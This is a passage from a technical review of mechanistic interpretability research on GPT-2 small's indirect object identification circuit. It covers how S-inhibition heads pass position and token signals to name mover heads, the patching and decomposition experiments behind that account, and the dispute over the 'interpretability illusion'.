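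The contrast between GPT-2 small and the other five models is hard to interpret because the five share a training recipe that differs from OpenAI's, and they scale their attention scores differently from GPT-2 small. The five are easier to compare with each other because only their seeds differ. At a threshold of 0.95, three of them still need two heads and the other two need three. Much larger models don't need many more heads. In seven instruction-tuned models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters, seven or fewer heads were enough to redirect the answer on this task at the 0.9 threshold.

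### The relay inside head 8.6

All of these experiments treat a head's output as a single block. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, split the weight matrices into smaller parts and looked for the connections between them. They approximate a matrix $W$ by a sum of simple components:

$$W x \approx \sum_c g_c\, (v_c^{\top} x)\, u_c$$

Each component reads the input along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. A component is active at a token when its gate $g_c$ is 1 and does nothing when it is 0. GPT-2 small has 6,144 components for each of 72 matrices, and on average 32 per matrix are active at any token. Two components are strongly connected if the first writes a lot in the direction that the second reads.

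A component's label consists of its number and the letter of its matrix, so 224O belongs to an output matrix and 101V to a value matrix. On the Mary and John prompt, Cao and colleagues traced the relay through head 8.6 as follows:

1. At S2, component 224O of duplicate token head 3.0 and component 228O of induction head 5.5 feed two value components of head 8.6, 2861V and 101V. Both of these respond to names and pronouns, and more strongly to repeated ones.
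2. At END, these value components drive several output components of head 8.6. Component 223O suppresses certain names, 260O promotes male pronouns, and 6080O is active when a name is likely to come next.
3. Components 223O, 260O and 6080O feed 122Q and 254Q, two query components of name mover 9.6.

The first step is the connection that comparisons of whole subspaces failed to show. Tests on repeated random tokens give some independent support for the components' labels. Of the components, 224O was the best at telling repeats from first occurrences, and 228O was among the best at responding to a repeated sequence.

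However, the connections are less exclusive than the list suggests. Among the components of head 3.0, 224O is only the third-strongest input to 2861V and the fourth-strongest to 101V. Cao and colleagues picked it partly because its behavior fits the head's known role, and they don't say what the stronger inputs do.

Output component 919O of head 8.6 doesn't fit the relay. It promotes female pronouns and has a larger estimated effect on the logit difference than any of the head's other output components, but it contributes little to the queries of 9.6. Cao and colleagues did not investigate why. The component may raise the logit of "Mary" through the kind of direct effect discussed above, bypassing the name movers' attention.

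### What the components show about name mover 9.6

The query components 122Q and 254Q respond to contexts that involve a person. In head 9.6, they match a key component, 293K, that responds to names. When Cao and colleagues deleted these pairs from the weights, the head's attention shifted away from "Mary". This supports the last link of the relay, since the query components that receive input from head 8.6 are among those head 9.6 needs to attend to the right name.

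More surprisingly, they found no component specific to "Mary" in what head 9.6 then copies. The value component with the largest effect at "Mary" is 740V, which responds to women and female words. It mainly suppresses an output component that predicts male names, and it also promotes one that predicts female names.

Taken literally, this would mean the head passes on a gender rather than a name. That can't be the whole mechanism, because many IOI prompts presumably contain two names of the same gender, and GPT-2 small still almost always gives the correct name a higher probability.

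The choice of prompt probably explains much of the result. Cao and colleagues ranked components by their estimated effect on the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Any component that distinguishes women from men will score well on that measure, even though it wouldn't help the model choose between "Mary" and "Anna". The same problem affects the male and female pronoun components of head 8.6.

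Cao and colleagues acknowledge several of these gaps. Some components are too broad. For example, one in head 5.5 represents "token after a name", but the circuit needs "token after John". Many components look alike, but only a few matter, and it is unclear why. The analysis also covers only one prompt. They did not run it on a prompt with three different names, which would have shown which components depend on the repetition.

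### Redundant paths

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split up attention scores instead of weight matrices, and did so on 256 prompts. Their method rests on the singular value decomposition, which writes a head's QK circuit as a sum of up to 64 independent terms. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ then becomes

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k} (x_i^{\top} u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k^{\top} x_j)$$

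Here $u_k$ is a direction on the query side, $v_k$ is a direction on the key side, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the term. Most terms are small or cancel each other out. When head 8.6 puts more than half of its attention on one token, about six terms consistently account for its score. Previous token head 4.11 mostly uses a single term, while duplicate token head 3.0 uses many, as expected for a head that has to compare whole tokens.

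These few terms reveal which earlier heads matter to a later one. Franco and Crovella measured how much each earlier head writes in the directions that name movers 9.9 and 10.0 use at END. With all 64 terms, many heads seemed to contribute, and the known connections were not visible. With only the important terms, head 8.6 stood out for both name movers, and 7.3 and 7.9 were also visible for 9.9.

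Repeating the procedure backwards from all three name movers produced a graph in which heads in layers 7, 8 and 9 are interconnected, so a signal can reach the name movers by several routes. This fits the other evidence that no S-inhibition head is indispensable. It also suggests that the four heads work partly in series, because a head in layer 7 can affect the name movers through a head in layer 8 as well as directly.

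To check that individual connections matter, Franco and Crovella removed or doubled the signal on each one they tested. With some exceptions, removing a signal lowered the logit difference and doubling it raised it. A change at a single receiver barely altered the residual stream, with a cosine similarity before and after generally above 0.999, so changes along the directions they identified have an effect out of proportion to their size.

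Another test of the redundancy removed the signals of two early heads, 0.9 and 0.11, from the residual stream for all later components. Removing either signal did significant damage, and removing both did more. Removing them only at the heads that the graph shows as receivers did less damage, apparently because other components read the same signals and can make up for part of the loss.

After filtering for the most frequent connections, 52% of the graph's heads belong to the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found, and the graph contains 69% of that circuit's heads. It leaves out the MLPs. More importantly for the relay, the method traces only effects on attention scores, which come through queries and keys. It can therefore show the step from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, but not the transfer of information from S2 to END, which goes through the values.

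### Why the heads attend to S2

The relay works only because the S-inhibition heads attend to S2, and Wang and colleagues list these attention patterns among the things they do not understand. Later work partly explains why head 8.6 attends to S2.

On the key side, heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 strengthen the match at S2, where the repetition can first be detected. In head 8.6, Cao and colleagues found a matching key component, 101K, which responds to names and pronouns, and more strongly to repeated ones. They also found a query component, 14Q, which responds to prepositions such as the final "to". Deleting this pair from the weights considerably reduced the head's attention from "to" to the second "John".

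Head 8.6 seems to attend from a preposition to a name, and more strongly if that name has occurred before. The deletion is good evidence that the pair matters for this attention pattern. But Cao and colleagues only recomputed the pattern with the edited weights, and did not report how the edit affects the model's answer.

Wang and colleagues found that no head significantly affects the S-inhibition heads' queries. This is consistent with a query that depends on the preposition, because their comparison prompts have the same verb and the same final "to", so patching can't detect anything that depends on either. The result shows that the queries don't depend on which names occur or whether one is repeated, but they could still depend on grammar.

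In Franco and Crovella's graph, head 2.8 attends to the verb of giving and contributes to the attention of S-inhibition head 8.6. The verb comes after S2, so this contribution can't be part of the key at S2 and presumably enters through the query at END. If so, the circuit may make some use of grammar to determine when to look for a repeated name, but not which name to output.

It is also unclear how duplicate token head 3.0 affects the keys. Cao and colleagues report that 101K receives input from head 3.0, which should increase attention to S2. In the patching experiments, however, head 3.0 had the opposite effect through the S-inhibition heads' keys and hurt performance. Both results could be true, since the first concerns one component of one head on one prompt and the second is an average over four heads and many prompts. Nobody has yet done the component-level analysis for heads 7.3,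 7.9 and 8.10, so it is unknown whether they locate S2 in the same way.

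## Whether the S-inhibition signal carries position or token identity

The S-inhibition heads make the name movers attend less to the first "John" (S1). Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads' output carries both the token identity and the position of the name to avoid, and that position has a little over twice the effect of token identity.

### Two signals that agree on ordinary prompts

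The token signal contains the identity of the repeated name, and it makes the name movers avoid that name wherever it occurs. The position signal contains information about where S1 is, and it makes the name movers avoid that place whatever name is there. ("Position" could mean several things, such as a distance or an order. Here it only has to distinguish the first name in the opening clause from the second.)

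As a simplification, suppose the two signals change a name mover's attention score for position $j$ by

$$\Delta s_j = -a\,[\,t_j = S\,] \;-\; b\,[\,j = S1\,]$$

where $t_j$ is the token at $j$, each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, and $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the token signal and the position signal. On an IOI prompt, both brackets are 1 at the first "John" and 0 at "Mary". The gap between the two names is therefore $a + b$, and no measurement of that gap on ordinary prompts can tell how much comes from each.

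Patching in activations from prompts with three different names doesn't help either. No name repeats in those prompts, so both signals disappear together.

### Patching in signals that disagree

To separate the signals, Wang and colleagues took the S-inhibition heads' output from other prompts, in which the repeated name or its place was different. In the example sentence, where Mary and John go to the store, the repeated name is "John" and it comes second in the opening clause. They made three kinds of change:

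- Put random names in the same places, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to". The repeated name still comes second, but the token signal now concerns "Bob", who isn't in the original sentence.
- Swap IO and S1, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". "John" is still the repeated name, but it now comes first.
- Exchange the roles, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The repeated name is now "Mary", which comes first, so both signals are the reverse of the original.

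Combinations of these changes give six sets of donor prompts, including the unchanged set. For each set, the model ran on the original prompt with the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads replaced by their outputs on the donor prompt. Everything after those heads ran as usual. Path patching is unsuitable here because it would have held the later heads fixed, and name movers, backup heads and negative heads affect one another.

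The logit difference in the table is always the score of the original IO name minus that of the original S name, so here "Mary" minus "John".

| Names in the donor prompt | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference | Linear fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | original | original | 3.55 | 2.31 + 0.99 = 3.30 | 0.25 |
| Alice, Bob, Bob | original | random | 2.45 | 2.31 + 0 = 2.31 | 0.14 |
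| John, Mary, Mary | original | inverted | 1.77 | 2.31 − 0.99 = 1.32 | 0.45 |
| John, Mary, John | inverted | original | −0.99 | −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32 | 0.33 |
| Bob, Alice, Bob | inverted | random | −1.96 | −2.31 + 0 = −2.31 | 0.35 |
| Mary, John, Mary | inverted | inverted | −3.16 | −2.31 − 0.99 = −3.30 | 0.14 |

The signals conflict in two of these rows, and the model's output follows the position signal both times. With the names John, Mary, Mary, the token signal counts against "Mary" and the position signal counts against the second name, which is "John" in the original sentence. The output still favors "Mary", by 1.77. With John, Mary, John, the token signal is correct but the position signal is wrong, and the output favors "John".

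When the position and token signals are both wrong, the normal result almost reverses, and the name movers attend to "John" and copy it. According to Wang and colleagues, the two signals together account for all of the average difference between the name movers' attention to IO and to S1.

The linear fit is

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for a random one and −1 for the inverted one. The average error in the table is 0.28, or just under 8% of the baseline (Wang and colleagues report 7%).

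All six errors are positive because the formula has no constant term. Adding a constant of 0.28 would leave both weights unchanged and reduce the average error to 0.10. The constant would represent a slight preference for "Mary" that doesn't depend on the S-inhibition heads. Consistent with this, the isolated circuit keeps a logit difference of 0.24 without those heads.

The experiment tests whether the effects of the position and token signals are additive. Inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.54 with the original token signal, 4.41 with a random one and 4.93 with the inverted one. These drops would be equal if the effects were exactly additive, and they are fairly close. The experiment can't test whether the position signal's effect is linear, because the signal takes only two values here.

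The S-inhibition signal carries token identity as well as position, though position has the larger effect. According to the fit, inverting the position signal divides the odds of "Mary" against "John" by about 100, while inverting the token signal divides them by about 7. The token effect is still enough to halve the logit difference, from 3.55 to 1.77.

A replication gave similar weights. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, repeated the experiment on their own set of IOI prompts, without the random names. Their best fit was

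$$0.048 + 2.005\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.768\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

Position has about 2.6 times the weight of the token here, compared with 2.3 times in the original experiment. The constant is close to zero, so a fixed preference for "Mary" may not be a general feature of the model.

### Where the token signal comes from

The duplicate token and induction heads both attend according to where S1 is, so Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads were the source of the position signal. To test this, they patched the output of these heads and compared the drop in logit difference with the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. The drop was at least 88% as large when the donor prompts altered the position signal, but less than 8% as large when the donor prompts had a different repeated name in the same places.

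The detectors therefore supply most of the position signal. They seem to supply little of the token signal, but how little depends on what the 8% is relative to, which Wang and colleagues don't specify. If it is relative to the effect of the matching change of name in the S-inhibition heads, the detectors contribute almost nothing to the token signal. If it is relative to the much larger drop of 4.54 from inverting position, it could be as much as 0.36, a third of the 1.10 drop from using random names.

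The most likely source of the token signal is the second "John". The residual stream at S2 starts with the vector for "John", and the S-inhibition heads attend there, so their OV circuits could copy the name directly, without input from a detector. Cao and colleagues found that one output component of head 8.6 suppresses certain names, which would fit this explanation, but the finding comes from a single prompt. Wang and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would change only the token's own contribution to the S-inhibition heads' values at S2.

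Even if the name comes directly from S2, the detectors could affect the token signal indirectly by helping the S-inhibition heads find S2. The knockouts provide weak evidence for this. By the linear fit, the token signal alone should give a logit difference of about 0.99. But without the duplicate token heads, the isolated circuit's logit difference is only 0.60, even though the induction heads still provide some position signal. One of the removed heads, head 0.10, strengthens the S-inhibition heads' attention to S2 by acting through their keys. The comparison is rough because the fit describes the full model.

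### Dividing the signals among the four heads

The experiments so far treat the four S-inhibition heads as a unit, but some might mainly carry position and others token identity. Mueller and colleagues tested for this by patching every subset of the four.

They scored each subset of heads by the mean squared error between their linear model's predictions and the actual logit differences, so lower is better. If a subset carries only the position signal, patching it from a prompt with the position inverted should lower the logit difference from 2.82 to −1.19, and patching it from a prompt with only the token inverted should leave it unchanged.

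| Heads patched | Error as carriers of the token | Error as carriers of position |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 | 4.07 | 12.03 |
| 7.9 | 2.80 | 7.90 |
| 8.6 | 4.21 | 5.81 |
| 8.10 | 2.82 | 7.28 |
| 7.3, 7.9 | 3.28 | 5.42 |
| 7.3, 8.6 | 4.82 | 4.17 |
| 7.3, 8.10 | 3.51 | 4.92 |
| 7.9, 8.6 | 5.05 | 3.15 |
| 7.9, 8.10 | 4.33 | 3.63 |
| 8.6, 8.10 | 5.71 | 3.00 |
| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| 7.3, 7.9, 8.10 | 6.79 | 3.08 |
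| 7.3, 8.6, 8.10 | 8.08 | 2.52 |
| 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 10.20 | 2.90 |

Mueller and colleagues assign position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the token to head 8.10, but the measured errors hardly support such a clear division. Head 7.9 alone has a slightly lower token error than head 8.10, and replacing 7.9 with 8.10 in the position set raises the error only from 2.45 to 2.52.

The errors are also large compared with the effects. A mean squared error of 2.82 corresponds to a typical error of 1.68 in the logit difference, while inverting the token signal should change the logit difference by only 1.54. Some of the error is unavoidable because the linear model ignores differences between prompts. But Mueller and colleagues don't list the error for patching no heads, so it is hard to tell whether patching head 8.10 as the carrier of the token signal does better than patching nothing.

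Other evidence shows that head 8.10 carries position too. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) used singular value decomposition to split each S-inhibition head's OV circuit into 64 terms, each of which writes along one fixed line in the residual stream. They found that one or two terms per head couple to name mover 9.9 far more strongly than the rest. Deleting the most strongly coupled term generally reduced that name mover's preference for IO over S1 by 7 to 14%, but made little difference in head 7.3.

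They then replaced the output of head 8.10 with a point on the line of one such term and moved the point along it, using 200 prompts, half with IO first and half with S1 first. Moving the point one way made 9.9 avoid the first name, and moving it the other way made 9.9 avoid the second, whichever name was there. The line comes from the weights, so the inserted output contained no information about the names in the prompt.

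This is strong evidence that a position signal can work on its own, but it is little evidence for or against the token signal. A single direction can encode whether a name came first or second, but it can hardly encode which of a hundred names it was. A search for single directions is therefore much more likely to find the position signal.

The position and token signals probably separate better within heads than between them. Mueller and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a set of directions until patching along them has the effect a hypothesis predicts. With 32 directions for each signal, the error fell to 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the token. The gain is clearer for the token, but even there the typical error is 1.44 (the square root of 2.08), close to the size of the effect. Selecting some of the heads' ordinary dimensions instead did almost as well for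 position, at 2.22, but less well for the token, at 2.35.

### A single direction for name position

If the position signal only distinguishes the first name from the second, a single direction in the residual stream might be enough to encode it. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) searched for one at END after layer 8, by which point all four S-inhibition heads have written their output and no name mover has read it.

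Patching along a direction $v$ of length one changes an activation $x$ to

$$x + (v^{\top}x' - v^{\top}x)\,v$$

where $x'$ is the activation on the donor prompt. Only the component along $v$ changes. The donor prompts had the two names in the opening clause swapped and the same giver, so a successful patch should make the model prefer "John".

They obtained the direction in two ways, by training it with DAS and by calculating the gradient of the name movers' attention scores, which gives the direction that most effectively shifts the heads' attention from one name to the other. For comparison, they used DAS to train a direction inside the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found unimportant for the task.

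| What they patched | Share of the logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction trained in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, keeping only the part that the name movers' queries can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction trained in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
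| The same, keeping only the part that the MLP's output matrix can read | 13.5% | 0.2% |

At a 100% reduction the two names have equal logits, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit. The residual stream result agrees well with the earlier experiment, in which inverting only the position signal reduced the logit difference by 128%, from 3.55 to −0.99.

Several other checks support the direction in the residual stream. Although it was trained on the final output alone, it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the gradient direction, which was calculated from the name movers' attention. Two random directions would have a similarity of about 0.03. The trained direction also clearly separates ABBA from BABA prompts, and the S-inhibition heads write along it.

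None of this is evidence against the token signal, because both prompts in each pair have the same repeated name, so the patches can't detect a signal that depends only on that name. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024), a later paper by the same researchers, describes the circuit as detecting both the position and the identity of the repeated name, and reports finding both kinds of information together at many places in the circuit. The queries of name mover 10.0 also represent the IO name, perhaps because the name movers in layer 9 have already written it at END.

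### How a patch can create a signal

Replacing the MLP's whole activation slightly helps the model, but replacing only its component along one direction removes almost half of the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch makes the MLP appear to carry the position signal.

Their explanation is that the direction combines two unrelated ones:

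$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

The disconnected direction differs between ABBA and BABA prompts, but nothing later in the model can read it. The dormant direction could affect the output, but has the same value on both kinds of prompt. Patching along either one alone does nothing. Patching along their sum measures the difference between the prompts along the disconnected direction and then writes part of that difference along the dormant one. If $W_{\text{out}}$ is the matrix through which the MLP writes to the residual stream, the MLP's output changes by

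$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, v_{\text{disconnected}}^{\top}(x' - x)\; W_{\text{out}}\, v_{\text{dormant}}$$

The MLP activation space has many disconnected directions. It has 3,072 dimensions and the residual stream has 768, so the null space of $W_{\text{out}}$ has at least 2,304 dimensions.

A toy network with three hidden units shows the effect. It turns an input $x$ into the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second value plus the third, for a total of $x$. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries $x$ to the output. Suppose the input is 1 and the donor input is 5. Patching along the sum of the first two units changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the donor's output, even though the patch did not change the third unit.

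The direction in GPT-2 small's MLP behaves much the same way. The part that $W_{\text{out}}$ maps to zero differs far more between ABBA and BABA prompts than the rest, and removing that part cuts the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the existence of such a direction can't be evidence of anything the MLP learned.

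They acknowledge that the results could also mean that the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry position and normally cancel out, and that patching one disrupts the cancellation. They consider this unlikely, partly because of the random weights and partly because the same argument would apply to every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

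Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". Several of them developed DAS, the method that found the MLP direction. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will often have a part with no effect. In their view, a patch that relies on such a part reveals something about the network's geometry.

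They support this with the toy network. The direction of the third unit, which alone carries the input to the output, also has a part that doesn't affect the output. Removing that part shrinks the direction from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with the smaller vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By this test, the good direction would be an illusion too.

That result holds only if the vector is left short. If it is rescaled to length one, as in an ordinary patch along a direction, the output is 5 again and the good direction passes. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it makes the loss smaller. The test still doesn't distinguish the two directions, because the illusory one also passes. In a network with a single output, all directions that affect the output have the same readable part, apart from its length, so the toy network can't show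 whether the test works.

Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, where rotating the hidden units makes the illusory direction the one the network uses. In GPT-2 small, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. Their argument therefore depends on treating an MLP as a meaningful unit, an assumption that also underlies the description of the IOI circuit in terms of heads.

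The other main disagreement is about how to measure success. Wu and colleagues point out that patching along the MLP direction flips only 4.2% of answers, which they take as a failure to find anything. They also object to using the share of the logit difference removed as the measure. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the logit difference without changing the answer.

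That example starts from a near tie, whereas GPT-2 small typically favors the correct name by about 33 to 1 on this task. Removing 46.7% of a typical logit difference of 3.5 reduces those odds to about 6 to 1, a real change even if "Mary" stays ahead. Makelov and colleagues therefore prefer the logit difference, since several components often contribute to one signal and none can flip the answer alone.

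A low flip rate can't show by itself that the MLP carries nothing, as Wu and colleagues' own results illustrate. When they trained a direction for name position in each head of layer 8 separately, every direction flipped 0% of answers, including those for heads 8.6 and 8.10. They conclude that the information is spread over several heads, not that these heads lack it. When they trained one direction on all the layer's heads and left out one head at a time, 8.6 and 8.10 mattered most, but those two together still flipped fewer than 20% of answers. Replacing the MLP's whole activation does no harm, which is stronger evidence that it carries nothing.

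The two groups largely agree on where the position signal is. Wu and colleagues' direction in the residual stream after layer 8 flipped about 70% of answers, while their direction in the MLP flipped 4%. They traced most of the signal to the attention heads of layer 8, though some was already present after layer 7.

They found almost no information about name position before END, which seems to conflict with the upstream test. Patching a direction trained on all 16 earlier tokens at layer 7 flipped only 3% of answers, although the detectors should have written the position signal at S2 by then. This is probably because heads 7.3 and 7.9 had already read S2, so the patch could reach the answer only through the S-inhibition heads in layer 8. Even when both signals change, no pair of heads flips more than 47% of answers.

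## What the position signal encodes

The position signal steers the name movers' attention away from the position where the repeated name first appeared, whatever name is there. The signal could encode that position in several ways. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the first "John" (S1) is the fourth token of the prompt, six tokens before the second "John" (S2), the second of the two names, and the token after "and".

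### Four readings

Small changes to the prompt distinguish the four readings. The table describes the position of S1 in the example sentence and four variants.

| Prompt | Token number | Distance to S2 | Order | Side of "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John… | 4 | 6 | second | after |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John… | 2 | 8 | first | before |
| It was a nice day. When Mary and John went to the store, John… | 10 | 6 | second | after |
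| When Mary and John went to the store on a sunny afternoon, John… | 4 | 10 | second | after |
| When Mary alongside John went to the store, John… | 4 | 6 | second | no "and" |

Swapping the names changes all four properties. Most of the experiments that established the position signal used this swap, so their results don't show which of the properties the signal encodes. Lengthening the opening changes only the absolute position, adding words between S1 and S2 changes only the distance, and replacing "and" with another connecting word leaves the other properties unchanged.

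Wang and colleagues patched in the S-inhibition heads' output from prompts with longer prefixes but the same distance between S1 and S2. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. If the signal encoded an absolute position, it would have given the name movers a position too late in the prompt for the repeated name, and the logit difference should have changed.

Wang and colleagues expected the signal to consist mostly of the distance between S1 and S2, because other researchers had already observed attention heads doing arithmetic on positions. But a longer prefix preserves the order of the names and which side of "and" each name is on, as well as the distance, so the signal could equally well encode either of those. They left the question open.

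Distance alone would also be an awkward signal for the name movers to use. In the example sentence, S1 is six tokens before S2 if it is the second name and eight if it is the first. In another template, "Then, Mary and John were thinking about going to the store. John wanted to give a drink to", S1 is the second name but is nine tokens before S2. No fixed distance cutoff can separate the first name from the second in both templates, so the model would have to combine the distance with the position of S2 to find S1. The order of the names, or which side of "and" a name is on, would identify the name more directly.

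### Features that depend on "and"

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that the signal is the side of "and". A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation $z$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set:

$$z \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a learned direction, called a feature, and $f_i$ is its strength, which is zero for most features at any given token. The vector $b$ is constant. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active.

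Kissane and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the combined output of the attention heads in each layer of GPT-2 small. In layer 5, which contains three of the circuit's four induction heads, they set the features at S2 to zero one at a time. Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when zeroed.

All three features are active on repeated tokens and depend on an earlier "and". Two matter most on BABA prompts and seem to indicate that the token's earlier mention came before "and", while the third matters most on ABBA prompts and seems to indicate that it came after. Path patching the features into the S-inhibition heads' values identified the same three, so they appear to be part of what those heads carry from S2 to END.

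Head 5.5 is the most likely source of these features within layer 5. The layer's other strong induction head, 5.1, mostly needs at least two matching tokens in a row to attend strongly. On random tokens, its attention to the token that induction would predict is below 0.3 when one token matches and above 0.7 when several do. Head 5.5's attention is about 0.7 with a single match. Only the name matches in the IOI prompts, which probably explains why head 5.1 is not in the circuit despite its high induction score on long repeated sequences.

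The most important features at S2 in layers 3 and 6 also depend on "and". Kissane and colleagues describe the layer 3 feature as active on tokens that were previously followed by "and" or "or", but in their examples the conjunction comes before the token's earlier mention. That order makes more sense for a feature linked to duplicate token head 3.0, which attends to S1, because S1 can't contain information about later words.

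The method could not trace the signal any further. Replacing the attention output of layers 7 and 8 with the autoencoders' reconstruction noticeably lowered the logit difference, so these autoencoders do not capture everything the S-inhibition heads write.

### Replacing "and"

Labels based on example texts can be misleading, so Kissane and colleagues also tested their hypothesis without the autoencoders. They replaced the attention output of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with the output from altered prompts. One set of these prompts had random names, filler text at the beginning and more filler between S1 and S2. The filler changed the absolute positions and the distance between S1 and S2, but S1 stayed on the same side of "and". Patching from these prompts preserved 93% of the logit difference.

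In another set, the only change was from "and" to "alongside", and the patch preserved 43%, far less than it did with three larger changes combined.

Both percentages are relative to a run in which the attention output of layers 5 and 6 at S2 is set to zero:

$$\text{share preserved} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{zero}}}{L_{\text{normal}} - L_{\text{zero}}}$$

where $L$ is the average logit difference. At 0% the patch is as harmful as removing the output entirely, and at 100% it does no harm. So 43% does not mean that the logit difference fell to 43% of its usual value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is normally 3.5 and falls to 1.5 when the two layers write nothing at S2. Preserving 43% would then leave it at about 2.4.

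The duplicate token heads in layers 0 and 3 kept their normal output in all of these runs, so the 93% is good evidence that the induction layers don't rely on absolute position or distance, but it doesn't rule out that the duplicate token heads send that information. The order of the names also stayed the same, so the 93% alone can't show whether the signal encodes their order or which side of "and" a name is on. The evidence against order comes from changing the connecting word.

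Kissane and colleagues repeated that experiment with other replacements:

| Replacement for "and" | Share preserved |
|---|---|
| plus | 0.678 |
| with | 0.469 |
| alongside | 0.436 |
| comma | 0.345 |
| besides | 0.332 |
| including | 0.289 |

None of these changes affects which name comes first, so if the induction layers encoded only the order of the names, every share should be close to 1. Five of the six are below one half, which is strong evidence that the signal isn't order alone.

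It is weaker evidence that the signal consists of the side of "and" alone, as Kissane and colleagues conclude. The 43% that remains with "alongside" could have several sources:

- The induction layers may also encode the order of the names or their distance, which "alongside" doesn't change.
- The "and" features may respond weakly to words that play a similar role. "Plus" is probably the closest of the six to "and" and preserves the most.
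- Some of what these layers write at S2 may have nothing to do with position. Heads 5.8 and 5.9, for example, help the S-inhibition heads attend to S2. Setting the layers to zero removes that help, and a patch from an "alongside" prompt may restore it.

### How "and" can identify a name

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, found features related to "and" independently. They traced them through the whole model on two prompts, which gives a plausible explanation of how the circuit uses the word. On the BABA prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the steps are:

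1. At "Mary", features mark the name as the second part of an "A and B" pattern.
2. At the second "John", an induction head attends to the token after the first "John", which is "and", and copies information about it.
3. At "to", the S-inhibition heads bring in this information, which leads the model to look for the name after "and".
4. A name mover finds the mark at "Mary" and copies the name.

The information copied in step 2 works as a pointer because only the first of the two names is immediately followed by "and". For BABA prompts, this explains how an induction head that attends to S1+1 can convey where S1 is, a question Wang and colleagues left open. The head only has to copy the token it attends to.

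On the ABBA prompt, the token after S1 is "went", so copying it would not help much. Ge and colleagues found that features at "went" collect information from several preceding tokens, mainly "and", and indicate that a pair of joined names has just ended. The induction head copies this information instead, and the model then uses it to locate the name before "and".

The ABBA case can't mirror the BABA case because attention only reaches backwards, so the vector at "Mary" can't encode that "and" comes next. According to Ge and colleagues, the name movers instead match a feature that marks the first mention of a seemingly important person or thing. They based this account on single examples and acknowledge that it might not generalize.

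Kissane and colleagues examined part of the same mechanism on 100 prompts. They followed the path from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the queries of name mover 9.9, and split both sides of the attention score into features. If feature $p$ has strength $f_p$ at S2 and feature $q$ has strength $g_q$ at one of the names, the pair contributes

$$f_p\, g_q\; \left(W_{OV}^{\text{inh}}\, d_p\right)^{\top} W_{QK}^{\text{mover}}\, k_q$$

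to the score, where $d_p$ and $k_q$ are the features' directions in the residual stream. (This leaves out how strongly head 8.6 attends to S2.) Eight such pairs accounted for 62% of the variance in the scores. The features on the query side were again the ones for repeated tokens that stood before or after "and". Only two features mattered much on the key side, and both seem to be active on names that follow "and".

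These pairs lower the second name's score on ABBA prompts, where it is the repeated name, and raise it on BABA prompts, where it is the correct answer. So the S-inhibition heads inhibit S1, as their name suggests, but also promote IO on BABA prompts.

This may be a consequence of backward-only attention. Only the second name can carry a mark of its position relative to "and", because the first name can't attend to the "and" that comes after it. One mark is enough because the choice between two names depends only on the difference between their scores. Raising the score of "Mary" changes that difference in the same way as lowering the score of "John".

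### A direction for first or second

Merullo and colleagues describe the signal differently, as an instruction to avoid either the first or the second name. Their evidence comes from the S-inhibition heads' output at END. They use singular value decomposition to split a head's OV circuit into 64 terms. Term $k$ has strength $\sigma_k$ and writes along a single direction, $u_k$.

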